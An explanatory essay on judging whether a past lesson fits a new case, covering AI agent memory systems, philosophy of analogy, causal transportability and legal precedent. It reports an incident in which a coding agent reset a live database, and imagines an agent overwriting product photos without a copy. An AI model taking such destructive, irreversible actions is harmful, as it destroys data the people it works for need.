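# Deciding whether a past lesson applies to a new situation

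## What does it mean for a past lesson to apply to a new situation?

A lesson is advice that someone takes from a past episode, usually a failure, and keeps for later use. Engineers keep lessons from accidents, hospitals keep them from operations that went wrong, and in recent years AI agents have kept them too. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that reads and produces text, works through a task step by step by running commands, editing files or browsing websites. After a failed task, the model can write down what went wrong, and the software can show it that note during a later task. It is hard to tell which later tasks the note will help with.

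Organisations had this difficulty before machines did. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that NASA expects a lesson to be significant, factually correct and "applicable", meaning that it identifies a specific design, process or decision. A reviewer can check all of that when the lesson is written, but whether the lesson applies to a particular job years later depends on the job. *An Intelligent Lessons Learned Process* (Weber, Aha and Muñoz-Ávila, 2000) found that organisations had procedures for collecting, validating and storing lessons, typically with a standalone search tool, but did not deal effectively with reuse. It proposed recording the conditions for reuse along with the lesson.

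A lesson comes from a past episode, called the source case, and might apply to a new situation, called a target case. It applies if the reason behind the lesson also holds in the target case.

### The lost customer names

Suppose a coding agent at a small online shop is asked to split the customers' name column in two. It writes a migration, which is a script that changes a database's structure and often moves its data, and runs the script on the database the whole company shares. The script deletes the old column before copying the names out. Nobody has a backup, so the names are lost. The agent stores the lesson "back up before migrating".

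Why is this good advice? Plenty of migrations do no harm. The shop lost its names because the script destroyed data, people needed that data, and there was no copy from which to restore it. That is the reason behind the lesson, and the four words of the lesson mention hardly any of it. (How to tell which facts belong to the reason is a harder question than it looks here.)

Later tasks may share the reason, or they may only sound alike. Likeness in wording, objects or topic is surface similarity, and it can come with or without a lesson that applies:

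| | The lesson applies | The lesson does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar wording** | Run a migration on the live billing database, which nobody has copied for a month | Run a migration on a throwaway test database, which a script rebuilds from scratch before every test |
| **Different wording** | Overwrite 40,000 product photos in cloud storage, with no undo | Correct a spelling mistake on a web page whose old versions the shop keeps |

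An agent that judged by wording alone would get the easy cases right (the billing migration and the spelling mistake) but would get the test database and the photos wrong.

If the agent stops to back up the test database before every run, it makes a false analogy, which means following a lesson in a target case where the reason behind the lesson does not hold. If it overwrites the photos without copying them first, it makes a missed analogy, which means not using a lesson in a target case where the reason does hold. Here the false analogy wastes a few minutes and some disk space, while the missed analogy loses the photos. In other cases, a false analogy can do more harm. Suppose the shop's website is exposing customers' addresses, and the fix is a migration that adds an access rule and deletes nothing. If the agent follows its lesson and first spends two hours on a full backup, the addresses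 stay exposed for two more hours.

Both definitions depend on the reason, not the outcome. An agent that overwrites the photos without a copy has still missed the analogy, even if it happens to upload a perfect new set. Similar wording doesn't guarantee that the agent uses the lesson either, because an agent in a hurry can still skip the backup of the billing database.

An agent can also be wrong about whether a database is disposable. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page lists a case from 28 July 2026 in which, according to a developer, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 reset a live database while repairing the schema of a personal project. Prisma, a tool for managing database migrations, uses a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it wipes at the start of every run without asking. According to Prisma, one connection string in the wrong field is therefore enough to erase a real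 database. One account collected by the AI Incident Database describes a command that was meant for a disposable test database but ran on production instead. An agent in that position could reason correctly that disposable databases need no backup and still lose all the data because it was wrong about which database it was using.

### How an agent keeps a lesson

A deployed language model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay the same from one task to the next, so most agents keep their lessons as text outside the model. After a task ends, the model reads the record of it and writes a reflection, which the software stores. When a later task looks similar, the software finds the reflection and pastes it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts.

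"Looks similar" usually means that two texts have similar embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. Software compares two embeddings **a** and **b** by computing the cosine of the angle between them, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when the directions coincide and falls as they diverge.

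The earliest well-known version of this loop needed no search. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that uses the record and score to write a short account of what went wrong. The actor then retries the same task with that account in its prompt. Only the latest one to three reflections stay in memory. On ALFWorld, a set of household chores simulated in text, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials, beating a strong agent without reflections by 22 percentage points.

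In one of their transcripts, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stands, picks up the mug, goes to desk 2, and tries to use a lamp that is not there. In its reflection, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. It also records that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second trial, the agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

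The transcript suggests that the reflection helped by telling the agent where the lamp was. *Reflexion* presents it as correcting a planning error, but on the successful trial the agent again took the mug before it used the lamp, so the order cannot have been the problem. The wrong diagnosis did no harm there because the source case and the target case were the same room and the lamp had not moved. In a different room the location would be worthless, and the agent would be left with advice about order that had nothing to do with its failure. An agent that reuses lessons across tasks therefore has to check whether each one fits.

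Shinn and colleagues suggested that later work replace their short list of reflections with a searchable database, such as one built on embeddings. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a system like this in *ReasoningBank*. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), which studies whether chance affects the lessons that models write, adapts *ReasoningBank*'s instructions for writing memories.

In ReasoningBank a language model first judges whether the episode succeeded, without seeing a correct answer. On one set of shopping tasks its verdict was right 72.7% of the time. The model then writes at most three memory items about the episode, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer content field. The shop's lesson might look like this:

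- **Title:** Back up before migrating.
- **Description:** Take a backup before running a database migration.
- **Content:** The migration deleted the old column before copying its values, and there was no backup. Before any migration, make a backup and test that it restores the data.

Under the instructions, items should generalise across tasks and not depend on a specific website or request. *ReasoningBank* (Yan and Lee, 2026), a Google blog post about the system, gives the web-browsing example of checking which page you are on before loading more results, to avoid getting stuck in endless scrolling.

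To retrieve a lesson, the system compares the wording of the new request with the wording of old requests, not with the lesson itself. It picks the closest past episode (just one, by default) and takes whatever items came out of that episode. The agent filed "back up before migrating" under a request to split a name column. That lesson would turn up for a request to replace the product photos only if the name-column request were the closest match in the store. Any earlier job involving photos would probably be a closer match.

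The prompt then includes each item's title and content, but not its description field, with the advice "You can use it when you feel it's relevant". At each step, the model must also discuss whether to use each item. The model therefore has to judge whether an item fits, but the design doesn't specify what makes an item relevant.

Even so, the system raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, on the website tasks of the WebArena benchmark from 40.5% without memory to 48.8%. On the shopping tasks alone, success rose from 39.0% to 49.7%. A memory built only from successes reached 46.5% on those tasks, so lessons from failures accounted for part of the gain, though the difference is about six tasks out of 187, which is modest evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues retrieved the four closest past episodes instead of one, success on the shopping tasks fell from 49.7% to 44.4%,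 still above the 39.0% without memory. The additional episodes were by construction less similar to the task, and the paper suggests they may have introduced conflicts or noise.

Some agents find notes without searching by embedding. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes notes that the model writes for itself, including corrections from the user. The software loads up to the first 200 lines of an index file into every session, and the model opens the detailed notes when it judges that it needs them. It therefore has to recognize from a line in the index that a note about databases may apply to a job about photos. The model may also read a note and not act on it because, according to the documentation, it treats such notes as "context, not enforced configuration".

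### Four places where the judgment can fail

Suppose the agent overwrites the 40,000 photos without keeping a copy, and the new set turns out to be wrong. The shop's owner sees one failure, but it could have happened in several ways.

The agent may have drawn the wrong lesson from the lost names. It might have concluded "run migrations at night", which has nothing to do with the loss, or "back up before changing the customers table", which is too narrow to help with anything else. "Back up before migrating" is better, but it names the action that went wrong without naming the danger, and that makes every later judgment harder.

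Retrieval selects which stored items the agent sees while it works on a task. A sound lesson may be in the store, but if the search returns notes on image sizes instead, the agent can't judge whether the lesson fits.

**Judging its fit.** Even when the lesson is in the prompt, the model may decide that it is only about databases and carry on. Choosing not to act on a retrieved lesson is called abstention. This is the right choice for the test database, but in the case of the photos it means the model has missed an analogy.

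**Adapting the lesson.** Finally, the model may see that the lesson applies and still apply it wrongly. For example, a database backup command copies tables but not photos in cloud storage, so an agent that follows the lesson literally and runs the command before overwriting photos leaves them unprotected. It needed to copy the photos somewhere else or turn on the storage service's version history, then check that an old photo could be restored. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents with memory, separates this error from the previous one in its analysis of failed runs: some agents adopted a memory whose assumptions did not fit the task, and some applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage.

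It is useful to keep the four apart because their repairs differ. For example, a better search doesn't fix a lesson that was wrong when the agent wrote it. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents use stored memories, 61–62% of the errors of three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. But on tasks where a memory conflicted with other evidence, retrieval failures accounted for 95.7% of the errors of one of those systems, LightMem. The memories tested were not specifically lessons from failure, so the exact figures may not apply to such lessons.

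*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the path from a stored record to a better result into similar stages: the record has to survive in storage, reach the model, enter its reasoning, and improve its actions. The paper's hypothesis is that the least reliable stage limits the whole process, so improving an earlier stage may not improve the result. For example, a search that brings up the backup lesson during the photo job doesn't help the shop if the model then dismisses it as a lesson about databases.

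## What makes two situations similar in the respects that matter?

The agent that dismisses the backup lesson during the photo job does so because photos are not database rows, which is a real difference. An agent that follows the lesson can point to an equally real similarity, that both jobs replace old content with new. Listing similarities and differences will not settle which agent is right, because either list could go on indefinitely.

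The philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this into an objection to similarity itself in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", from the early 1970s. Part of the objection is arithmetic. Suppose that things are similar to the extent that they share properties, and that belonging to any class of things counts as a property. A world of n things then has 2ⁿ − 1 such properties, and any two things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them. If the world consists of four jobs at the shop (the migration that lost the names, the billing migration, the photo replacement and the spelling correction), every pair shares 4 of the 15 properties. By this measure, the spelling correction is as similar to the migration that lost the names as the billing migration is.

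Most of those properties are trivial, such as belonging to the class that contains only the photos and the spelling correction. But if only important properties count, someone has to decide which ones are important, and Goodman argued that this changes with the person and the purpose. At an airport, a bystander notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the owner cares about where they are going. Similarly, if one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid and a third holds water with red vegetable dye, the first two look more alike because both are colourless. To a thirsty person, the first and third are more alike because both are drinkable.

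Once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. Calling two drinks similar in being safe to drink just means that both are safe to drink. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes the remark that "is similar to" functions as "little more than a blank to be filled". Predictions also need a named respect. Any new point on a graph lies on some curve through the earlier points, so the future will resemble the past in some respect whatever happens. An agent that expects the next migration to go like the last one therefore hasn't predicted anything until it specifies how the two will be alike.

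Medin and colleagues, who are psychologists, took the objection seriously but thought the concept of similarity could withstand it, because comparing two things helps fix the respects in which they are compared. In one experiment they describe, people judged a raccoon and a snake much more similar when the context was pets than when they had no context. This helps explain how people reach definite judgments, but those judgments can still rest on the wrong respects. Embeddings have the same limitation. Training determines what raises or lowers the cosine between two texts, so the score is definite, but nobody chose those factors with lost data in mind.

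### A connection between the likeness and the outcome

Two things can be genuinely similar in a way that has no bearing on the conclusion being drawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, which counters the common textbook advice that more similarities make an analogy stronger. Sameness of colour among swans follows the same logical rules as congruence among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

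The philosopher Mary Hesse (1966) arranged an analogy as a table, with the source case in one column and the target case in the other. Horizontal relations are similarities between the two cases, and vertical relations connect the features within each case. Hesse required some observable similarity between the cases. She also required the vertical relations to be causal, so that the shared features help bring about the feature one wants to infer. Finally, no essential property or causal relation of the source may be known to be missing from the target. This is close to what psychologists call structural similarity, which is similarity in the relations, especially the causal ones, that produced the outcome.

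Her conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid. He knew of no causal link between those features and attraction to pointed metal, but it was still a good guess. The word "essential" is also hard to apply without knowing the purpose of the analogy.

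The philosopher Paul Bartha repaired the account in 2010 with two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- **Prior association:** in the source case, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. It may be causal, but it may also be a proof or a strong correlation.
- **Potential for generalisation:** there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, and no known difference that would break it.

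The encyclopedia's example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Hesse's third condition might rule out this analogy because rectangles and boxes differ in a property as basic as their number of dimensions. Bartha would look at the proof instead. For a rectangle with sides a and b, the perimeter fixes the sum a + b, and the area is the product ab. The product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the best rectangle is a square. For a box with sides a, b and c, the surface area fixes the sum of three face areas, ab + bc + ca, and their product is (abc)², the square of the volume. The product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is also largest when they are equal, so the volume is largest when the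 face areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The extra dimension changes which quantities are added, but both proofs depend on the same fact about products.

The same procedure works on the shop's lesson. If the photo job would also destroy data that people need and nobody has copied, the connection still holds. The difference between photos and database rows doesn't matter, just as the third dimension didn't. The connection doesn't hold for the throwaway test database, because nobody needs its contents.

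Some similarities count against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but ancient Mars is the better candidate because the Antarctic microbes live there in spite of the cold. Similarly, suppose the agent had rehearsed the failed migration on a small sample, and the rehearsal missed the problem. A new migration without a rehearsal is less like the old one, but that difference is no reason to set the lesson aside, because skipping the rehearsal makes failure more likely.

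Bartha's second condition covers only known differences. An agent that has never checked whether the photo storage keeps old versions knows of no difference that would break the connection, so the analogy meets the condition. For Bartha, a good analogy of this kind shows only that a conclusion is plausible enough to investigate, so this weakness is less serious than it looks. The agent has good reason to look up the storage settings before it spends an hour copying photos.

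### Norton's case for local facts

The philosopher John Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argued that inductive inferences are supported by facts particular to each domain, not by universal rules. His book *The Material Theory of Induction* applies this view to analogy and lists some reasonable analogies that failed. The dark depressions on the moon resemble seas, but they contain no water. Heat flows from hot to cold much as a fluid would, so scientists inferred that it was a substance that could not be created or destroyed. Light is a wave, like sound, so they supposed that it also needed a medium, the ether. Norton argues that adding a causal requirement would not have prevented these mistakes. The ether, for example, would have been causally connected with light waves if it had existed.

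Norton expects that each repair to any general test will add another condition, and that each condition will leave something for intuition to decide. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* similarly objects that Bartha's criteria depend on ambiguous terms such as "essential", "relevant" and "critical".

Norton would replace the general test with a fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The same thing happens on earth when the rising sun strikes mountain tops, so he concluded that the moon has mountains. The inference is good because light casts shadows in the same way in both places, regardless of how much the moon otherwise resembles the earth. In the shop, the corresponding fact might be that the database and the photo storage both discard old content as soon as something replaces it. An agent can look up that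 fact, unlike whether photos are "similar" to databases.

This is good advice where the common fact is easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is often hard to find, as when people argue from life on earth to life on other planets, and that Norton's theory then offers no useful way to evaluate most analogies. Bartha (2020), replying to Norton, agrees that no universal schema exists. An agent must also know which of the many facts about the storage service to look up. The best guide is the connection in the source case, which is Bartha's starting point. So, at least for this purpose, the two views are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because the agent can use the old failure to decide what to check in the new case but needs facts about the new case to settle whether the lesson applies.

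### Determination rules

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Davies and Russell worked out what one would have to know for an analogy to be a strict proof. In their example, Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang of the same model and in the same condition. If Bob's car is worth $3500, John's probably is too. But if Bob's car is red, we can infer nothing about the color of John's. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so the amount of similarity cannot explain why only the first one works.

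The difference lies in some background knowledge. People know that make, model, year and condition determine a car's price, and that they do not determine its colour. In symbols, F determines G when

∀x, y: F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y).

If F determines G, any two cases that agree on F also agree on G. In the simplest version, either everything with property P has property Q, or nothing with P has Q. One observed case with both P and Q rules out the second possibility, so every other case with P must also have Q.

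Davies and Russell deliberately made determination rules weaker than ordinary rules such as "every such Mustang is worth $3500". Anyone who had the ordinary rule could price John's car without looking at Bob's, so the analogy would be redundant. A determination rule only specifies which facts matter, so the answer has to come from the past case.

Let F be a file's storage service and version-history setting, and let G be whether the shop can restore the file after someone overwrites it. Last month an agent overwrote a supplier's price list in service A, with version history off, and the shop could not restore it. The product photos are also in service A with version history off. If F determines G, the shop will not be able to restore the photos either if someone overwrites them. It doesn't matter to the argument that the price list was one spreadsheet and the photos are 40,000 images.

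Suppose instead that version history is on for the photos. Then no conclusion follows from the rule, because it covers only cases that match in F. Cases that differ in F may still have the same outcome, for example if the service deletes old versions after an hour. An agent that treats a mismatch as proof that it can ignore the lesson makes a logical mistake.

A single failure can't show which factors determine an outcome, because refuting a determination rule takes two cases that match on its factors but differ in outcome. One failed migration is therefore consistent even with the rule that the hour of the day determines whether a migration loses data, which is how an agent could arrive at "run migrations at night". A harmless migration at the same hour would refute that rule. Adding factors to a rule makes it safer, because fewer pairs of cases can contradict it, but also less useful, because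 a new case has to match the old one on every factor. With enough factors, the lesson applies only to an exact repeat of the original job.

People often make discoveries by analogy without knowing all the factors that determine the outcome. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. Nobody could have listed every factor that determines what a drug does, as a determination rule would require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that justifying such a rule is at least as hard as justifying the analogy it was supposed to support.

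That seems right about analogy in general, but a bit harsh on the practical proposal. People often know which factors matter long before they can predict the result. Davies and Russell point out that no theory can derive a country's vocabulary and grammar from facts about the country, but nationality still determines native language, "with a few exceptions". A rule with exceptions no longer gives a valid deduction. Davies's later paper, *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), defines a statistical counterpart of determination, called uniformity.

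### Carrying a causal effect to a new population

Many lessons are about how often something helps, so a rule without exceptions doesn't suit them. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) addresses the statistical version of the problem. Suppose researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. The paper examines when the researchers can apply the result there, which it calls transportability.

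Some notation first. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y if someone sets the treatment to x, as an experimenter does, instead of merely finding people who chose x. Let z be a person's age group, and let a star mark New York. If the treatment works the same way on people of the same age in both cities, then

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z).

The first factor comes from the trial in Los Angeles, and the second is the share of each age group in New York. To see what the formula does, take some invented numbers. Among younger people, 80% recover with the treatment and 60% without it. Among older people, 40% recover with the treatment and 50% without it, so it does them harm. In New York, 40% of people are in the younger group and 60% in the older. The recovery rate with treatment would be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.56, and without it 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.54. The same sums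 for other places give:

| | Los Angeles | New York | A retirement town |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of older people** | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| **Recover with treatment** | 68% | 56% | 48% |
| **Recover without treatment** | 57% | 54% | 52% |
| **Effect, in percentage points** | +11 | +2 | −4 |

"Give everyone the treatment" is a sound lesson in Los Angeles but a harmful one in the retirement town because the mix of ages is different, even though the treatment affects each age group the same way everywhere. An agent's experience with backups is also an average, taken over its past migrations. If most of those migrations deleted something, the agent may overrate full backups for a team whose migrations nearly always just add columns.

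Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to determine when the formula is valid. It starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here age affects who seeks treatment (Z → X) and recovery (Z → Y), and treatment affects recovery (X → Y). The researcher then adds a square node, S, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. In this case S points only to age. Leaving out an arrow from S is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because the researcher is then assuming that the mechanism is the same in both populations. With no arrow from S to recovery, the researcher assumes that a sixty-year-old in New York responds as a sixty-year-old in Los Angeles does.

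The formula then follows in a few steps. Moving to New York means conditioning on a particular value of S, written s∗:

P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s∗) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s∗) P(z | do(x), s∗).

The second equality splits the population by age. In the diagram, S can influence recovery only through age, so once z is given, s∗ makes no further difference and drops out of the first factor. (Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables with this property S-admissible.) Treatment does not change anyone's age, so the second factor is P∗(z).

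Suppose the researchers had recorded language skill instead of age, and the scores differ between the cities. Skill has no effect on recovery here, but it is correlated with age. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier in life but are no older, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers may need to adjust the result. The data on treatment, skill and recovery can be the same in both situations, so collecting more of it would not help. The researchers need to know why the scores differ.

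Which variable S points to matters just as much. If S points only to the treatment, because New Yorkers are more likely to seek it, the researchers can ignore S, because the trial assigned treatment at random rather than by choice. If S points directly to recovery, reweighting by age will not help. If S points to every variable, the two populations may have no mechanism in common, and the trial has no bearing on New York.

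Once the diagram is drawn, deciding whether a causal effect carries over is mechanical. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a necessary and sufficient criterion, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) extends the treatment to arbitrary selection diagrams. Drawing the diagram is the difficult part, and no algorithm in this line of work does it.

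### Judging fit when the cause is only partly known

Whether the missing piece is a prior association, a warranting fact, a determination rule or a diagram, someone has to know something about why the old outcome occurred, and no measure of overall similarity can replace that knowledge. Language models often get causes wrong, as with the mug and the desk lamp. An agent that has just lost a column of names may have only a rough idea of the cause, but it can still do better than guess.

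Sometimes the missing fact does not affect the decision. In the example above, if q is the share of older people, the average effect of the treatment is 0.2(1 − q) − 0.1q, or 0.2 − 0.3q, which is positive whenever q is below two thirds. A doctor who knows only that between 50% and 60% of New Yorkers are in the older group can tell that the average effect there is positive, between 2 and 5 points. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that background knowledge may be partial, and they say one use of the analysis is to find out how sensitive a conclusion is to what nobody knows.

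Extra assumptions can also fill a gap, if there are grounds for them. The general theorems allow for the worst case, in which every variable might change the size of the effect. But if researchers have good reason to think the treatment helps everyone equally, the age mix no longer matters.

Several past cases are better than one. Bareinboim and Pearl showed in later work that experiments from different places can be combined to settle a question about a new place even when no single experiment could. For drawing a lesson, a second failure is most useful when it looks unlike the first. If the shop also loses a settings file because someone overwrote it at noon without a copy, then the loss didn't depend on databases or late hours, and the lack of a copy is a more likely cause.

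The agent can also consider two explanations and check whether they lead to different decisions about the current job. Perhaps the names vanished because there was no copy, or perhaps the real trouble was that nobody had tried the script on a sample first. If the photos have no copy and the upload script is untested, both explanations are reasons for caution, and the agent need not choose between them. If the storage keeps every old version but the script is untested, only the second is a reason for caution, so it is worth finding out which is right. Franklin ended his list of likenesses with "Let the experiment be made," and in the shop the experiment could be to overwrite one unimportant photo and try to get it back.

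## How do judges decide that a precedent does not govern a new case?

A judge who is unsure whether an old decision governs a new dispute cannot run a test to find out, the way an agent can test the photo storage by overwriting one photo. Instead, lawyers in common law countries, such as England and the United States, have developed ways of arguing about whether a precedent applies.

A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law that other courts must consider in later cases. Most cases set no precedent because the two sides disagree only about what happened. Lower courts must follow the precedents of the courts above them, even those they think are mistaken.

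Judges must follow only the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, which is the ruling on the law that the earlier court needed to reach its result. Anything else the earlier judges wrote about the law is *obiter dicta*, remarks in passing, which later courts may disregard. Leggatt (2024), in *Precedent in English Law*, quotes Chief Justice Vaughan's 1672 test, under which an opinion has no authority if the court could have given the same judgment while holding the contrary opinion.

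A court that doesn't want to follow a precedent has two options. One is to overrule it, which means declaring it wrong and ending its force. Only some courts have that power, and they use it sparingly. The House of Lords, the UK's highest court until 2009, did not allow itself to overrule its own decisions until 1966. Burrows (2024) counts 14 cases in which it expressly used that power. Its successor, the Supreme Court, overruled one of its own 2014 decisions in 2026, a step that i-law's *Controversial judgment overrules earlier Supreme Court decision in Cheshire West case* (2026) calls unusual.

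A court can also avoid following a precedent by distinguishing it. The court points to a relevant difference in the facts and decides the new case differently, without calling the precedent wrong. Any court can do this, even a junior one.

### The snail in the ginger beer

In August 1928 a friend bought Mrs Donoghue ginger beer in an opaque bottle at a café in Paisley, Scotland. She had drunk some when, by her account, a decomposed snail floated out of the bottle. Because her friend had paid, Mrs Donoghue had no contract with anyone, and she sued the manufacturer. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held by three to two that, if her story was true, the manufacturer had owed her a duty to take care.

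It is less obvious what the decision is a precedent for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the legal philosopher Grant Lamond points out that the bottled product was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and something that could injure people if its maker was careless. If the ruling is about beverages, it covers lemonade but not tinned meat. If it is about articles for human use, it also covers shampoo, and under the widest description it covers a badly built car.

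The judges' words in *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, known in full as *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v. Stevenson*, don't settle how generally to state its rule. The summary at the head of the official report refers to a "product intended for human consumption". Lord Atkin, one of the majority, described the question more narrowly, as one about "an article of drink". But he also reasoned from the command to love your neighbour to a legal duty not to injure your neighbour, which goes well beyond manufacturers. Lawyers usually choose a level of generality by reading the whole judgment, especially its reasons, but sometimes even that leaves the matter open.

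The judges in Donoghue v Stevenson had trouble deciding how far older cases applied. Lord Buckmaster, who dissented, relied on an 1842 decision against a person hurt when a carriage broke down. He saw nothing special about carriages, so he read that decision as protecting the makers of any article, including ginger beer. Mrs Donoghue's lawyers also faced a recent Scottish case about mice in ginger beer bottles. Nobody thought it mattered that the earlier case involved mice and hers a snail. Her lawyers conceded that the two cases were indistinguishable and asked the Lords to reject the earlier one.

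The lesson "Back up before migrating" is ambiguous in the same way. "Migrating" could mean only migrations, any change to a database, or anything that destroys data without leaving a copy. A judge can look for the right level of generality in pages of written reasons, but an agent may have only a sentence or two.

### Distinguishing, step by step

The encyclopedia's example of distinguishing involves a trust, an arrangement in which one person (the trustee) holds property for the benefit of another (the beneficiary). A trustee wrongfully gives some of the property away, and the beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. Three facts favour her:

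1. The recipient has received trust property.
2. The transfer was a breach of trust.
3. The recipient paid nothing for it.

Other facts favour the recipient, who acted in good faith and got the property from someone with the legal power to transfer it. If the court orders the recipient to return the property because of the three listed facts, those facts are the core of the ratio.

In a later case, a recipient also receives trust property in breach of trust and without paying, but she has since used it as security for a loan. The old ratio covers her because all three facts are present. The court may still let her keep the property by ruling that such a recipient need not return it *if she has relied on the gift to her disadvantage*.

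Only two formal limits apply to a ruling that distinguishes a precedent. It must keep all the factors of the old ratio, and it must still support the old result. The ruling about reliance meets both limits, because it includes the three facts and would still require the first recipient, who had not relied on the gift, to return it. A ruling that anyone who acted in good faith may keep the property would not support the old result, since the first recipient acted in good faith and lost. To make that ruling, a court would have to overrule the first case, if it had the power. A court must therefore either follow a precedent or distinguish it.

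The shop's agent could check its exceptions the same way. "Back up before migrating, unless a script rebuilds the database from scratch" passes, because no script could have rebuilt the customers' names. "Back up before migrating, unless the deadline is close" fails if the deadline was close when the names were lost.

But the limits are so weak that a court could distinguish the trust case because the new recipient is called Tom. In *Reasoning by Precedent*, Stevens (2018) imagines a parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for cleaning hers, and justifies the difference by saying that one of them has a missing tooth. Strictly speaking, the parent is consistent. Ruling out such distinctions requires a view of what a precedent is.

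### Rules, principles and reasons

Joseph Raz, Frederick Schauer and Larry Alexander have each defended a version of the view that a precedent lays down a rule, much as a statute does. This view explains why lawyers work so hard to separate the ratio from the dicta. It also explains how a precedent can constrain a judge who disagrees with it, because she applies the rule without reconsidering whether it is a good one.

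Distinguishing is awkward for the view that the ratio is a rule, because a trial court that distinguishes a decision of the highest court would then be rewriting a rule it has no power to overrule. One revision of this view, which the encyclopedia traces to Raz, allows a court to make only the changes that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. Judges sometimes ask what the earlier court would have done, but no law requires them to, and often they don't.

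Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin admit that their model cannot separate distinguishing from overruling. Rigoni (2014), in *Legal Rules, Legal Reasoning, and Nonmonotonic Logic*, objects that trial courts would then be no more constrained than the highest court of appeal. This is a serious objection to an account of what courts do. It is weaker against a proposal about what they ought to do, and Alexander and Sherwin would be content for courts to give up distinguishing.

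On a second view, associated with Ronald Dworkin, a precedent's authority comes from the principles that justify it. Leggatt, a Supreme Court judge whom Dworkin taught, reports that Dworkin called the two approaches "precedent as edict" and "precedent as example". If precedents are examples, it makes sense that judges explain their decisions at length and rarely word a ratio exactly. It also makes sense that courts distinguish a precedent when its justification doesn't extend to the new facts. The agent should likewise set its past lesson aside for the throwaway test database, because the reason for the lesson doesn't extend to it.

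But courts also distinguish precedents whose justification does extend to the new facts, because something else outweighs it. Suppose the shop's website is exposing customers' addresses, and this time the fix also deletes a column that nobody has backed up. The reason for making a backup still fully applies, but leaving the addresses exposed for two more hours may be worse than losing the column. The view has another problem in law. A court has to follow or distinguish a precedent only if the ratio covers the new case, whereas if the underlying principles were binding instead, courts would also be bound in cases that are merely analogous.

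Lamond has a third view, which he set out in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005). A precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. The ratio lists the facts that were enough to win, given everything on the other side. A new fact may tip the balance, so a court can distinguish on that ground. It cannot rely on a fact that was already present in the first case, such as the recipient's good faith, because that would imply that the first court weighed the reasons wrongly. (Researchers have turned this idea into formal models, in which lists of factors stand for the reasons on each side.)

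This account fits distinguishing best, but it is harder to apply to a judge who thinks the precedent was wrong from the start. Such a judge may feel that almost any difference is enough, for example that the new trust concerns land and the old one concerned jewellery. Lamond answers that the difference must itself strengthen the case against the old result. If land raises no special considerations here, the judge must follow the precedent. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. Even if they can, they still have to decide how to describe each reason. Rigoni imagines a court that declares a 305-pound pet lion a nuisance, followed by a case about a 300-pound lion. The reason "weighs 305 pounds" is absent from the second case, but the reason "is very large" is present in both. The snail example raised the same problem, and none of the three views avoids it.

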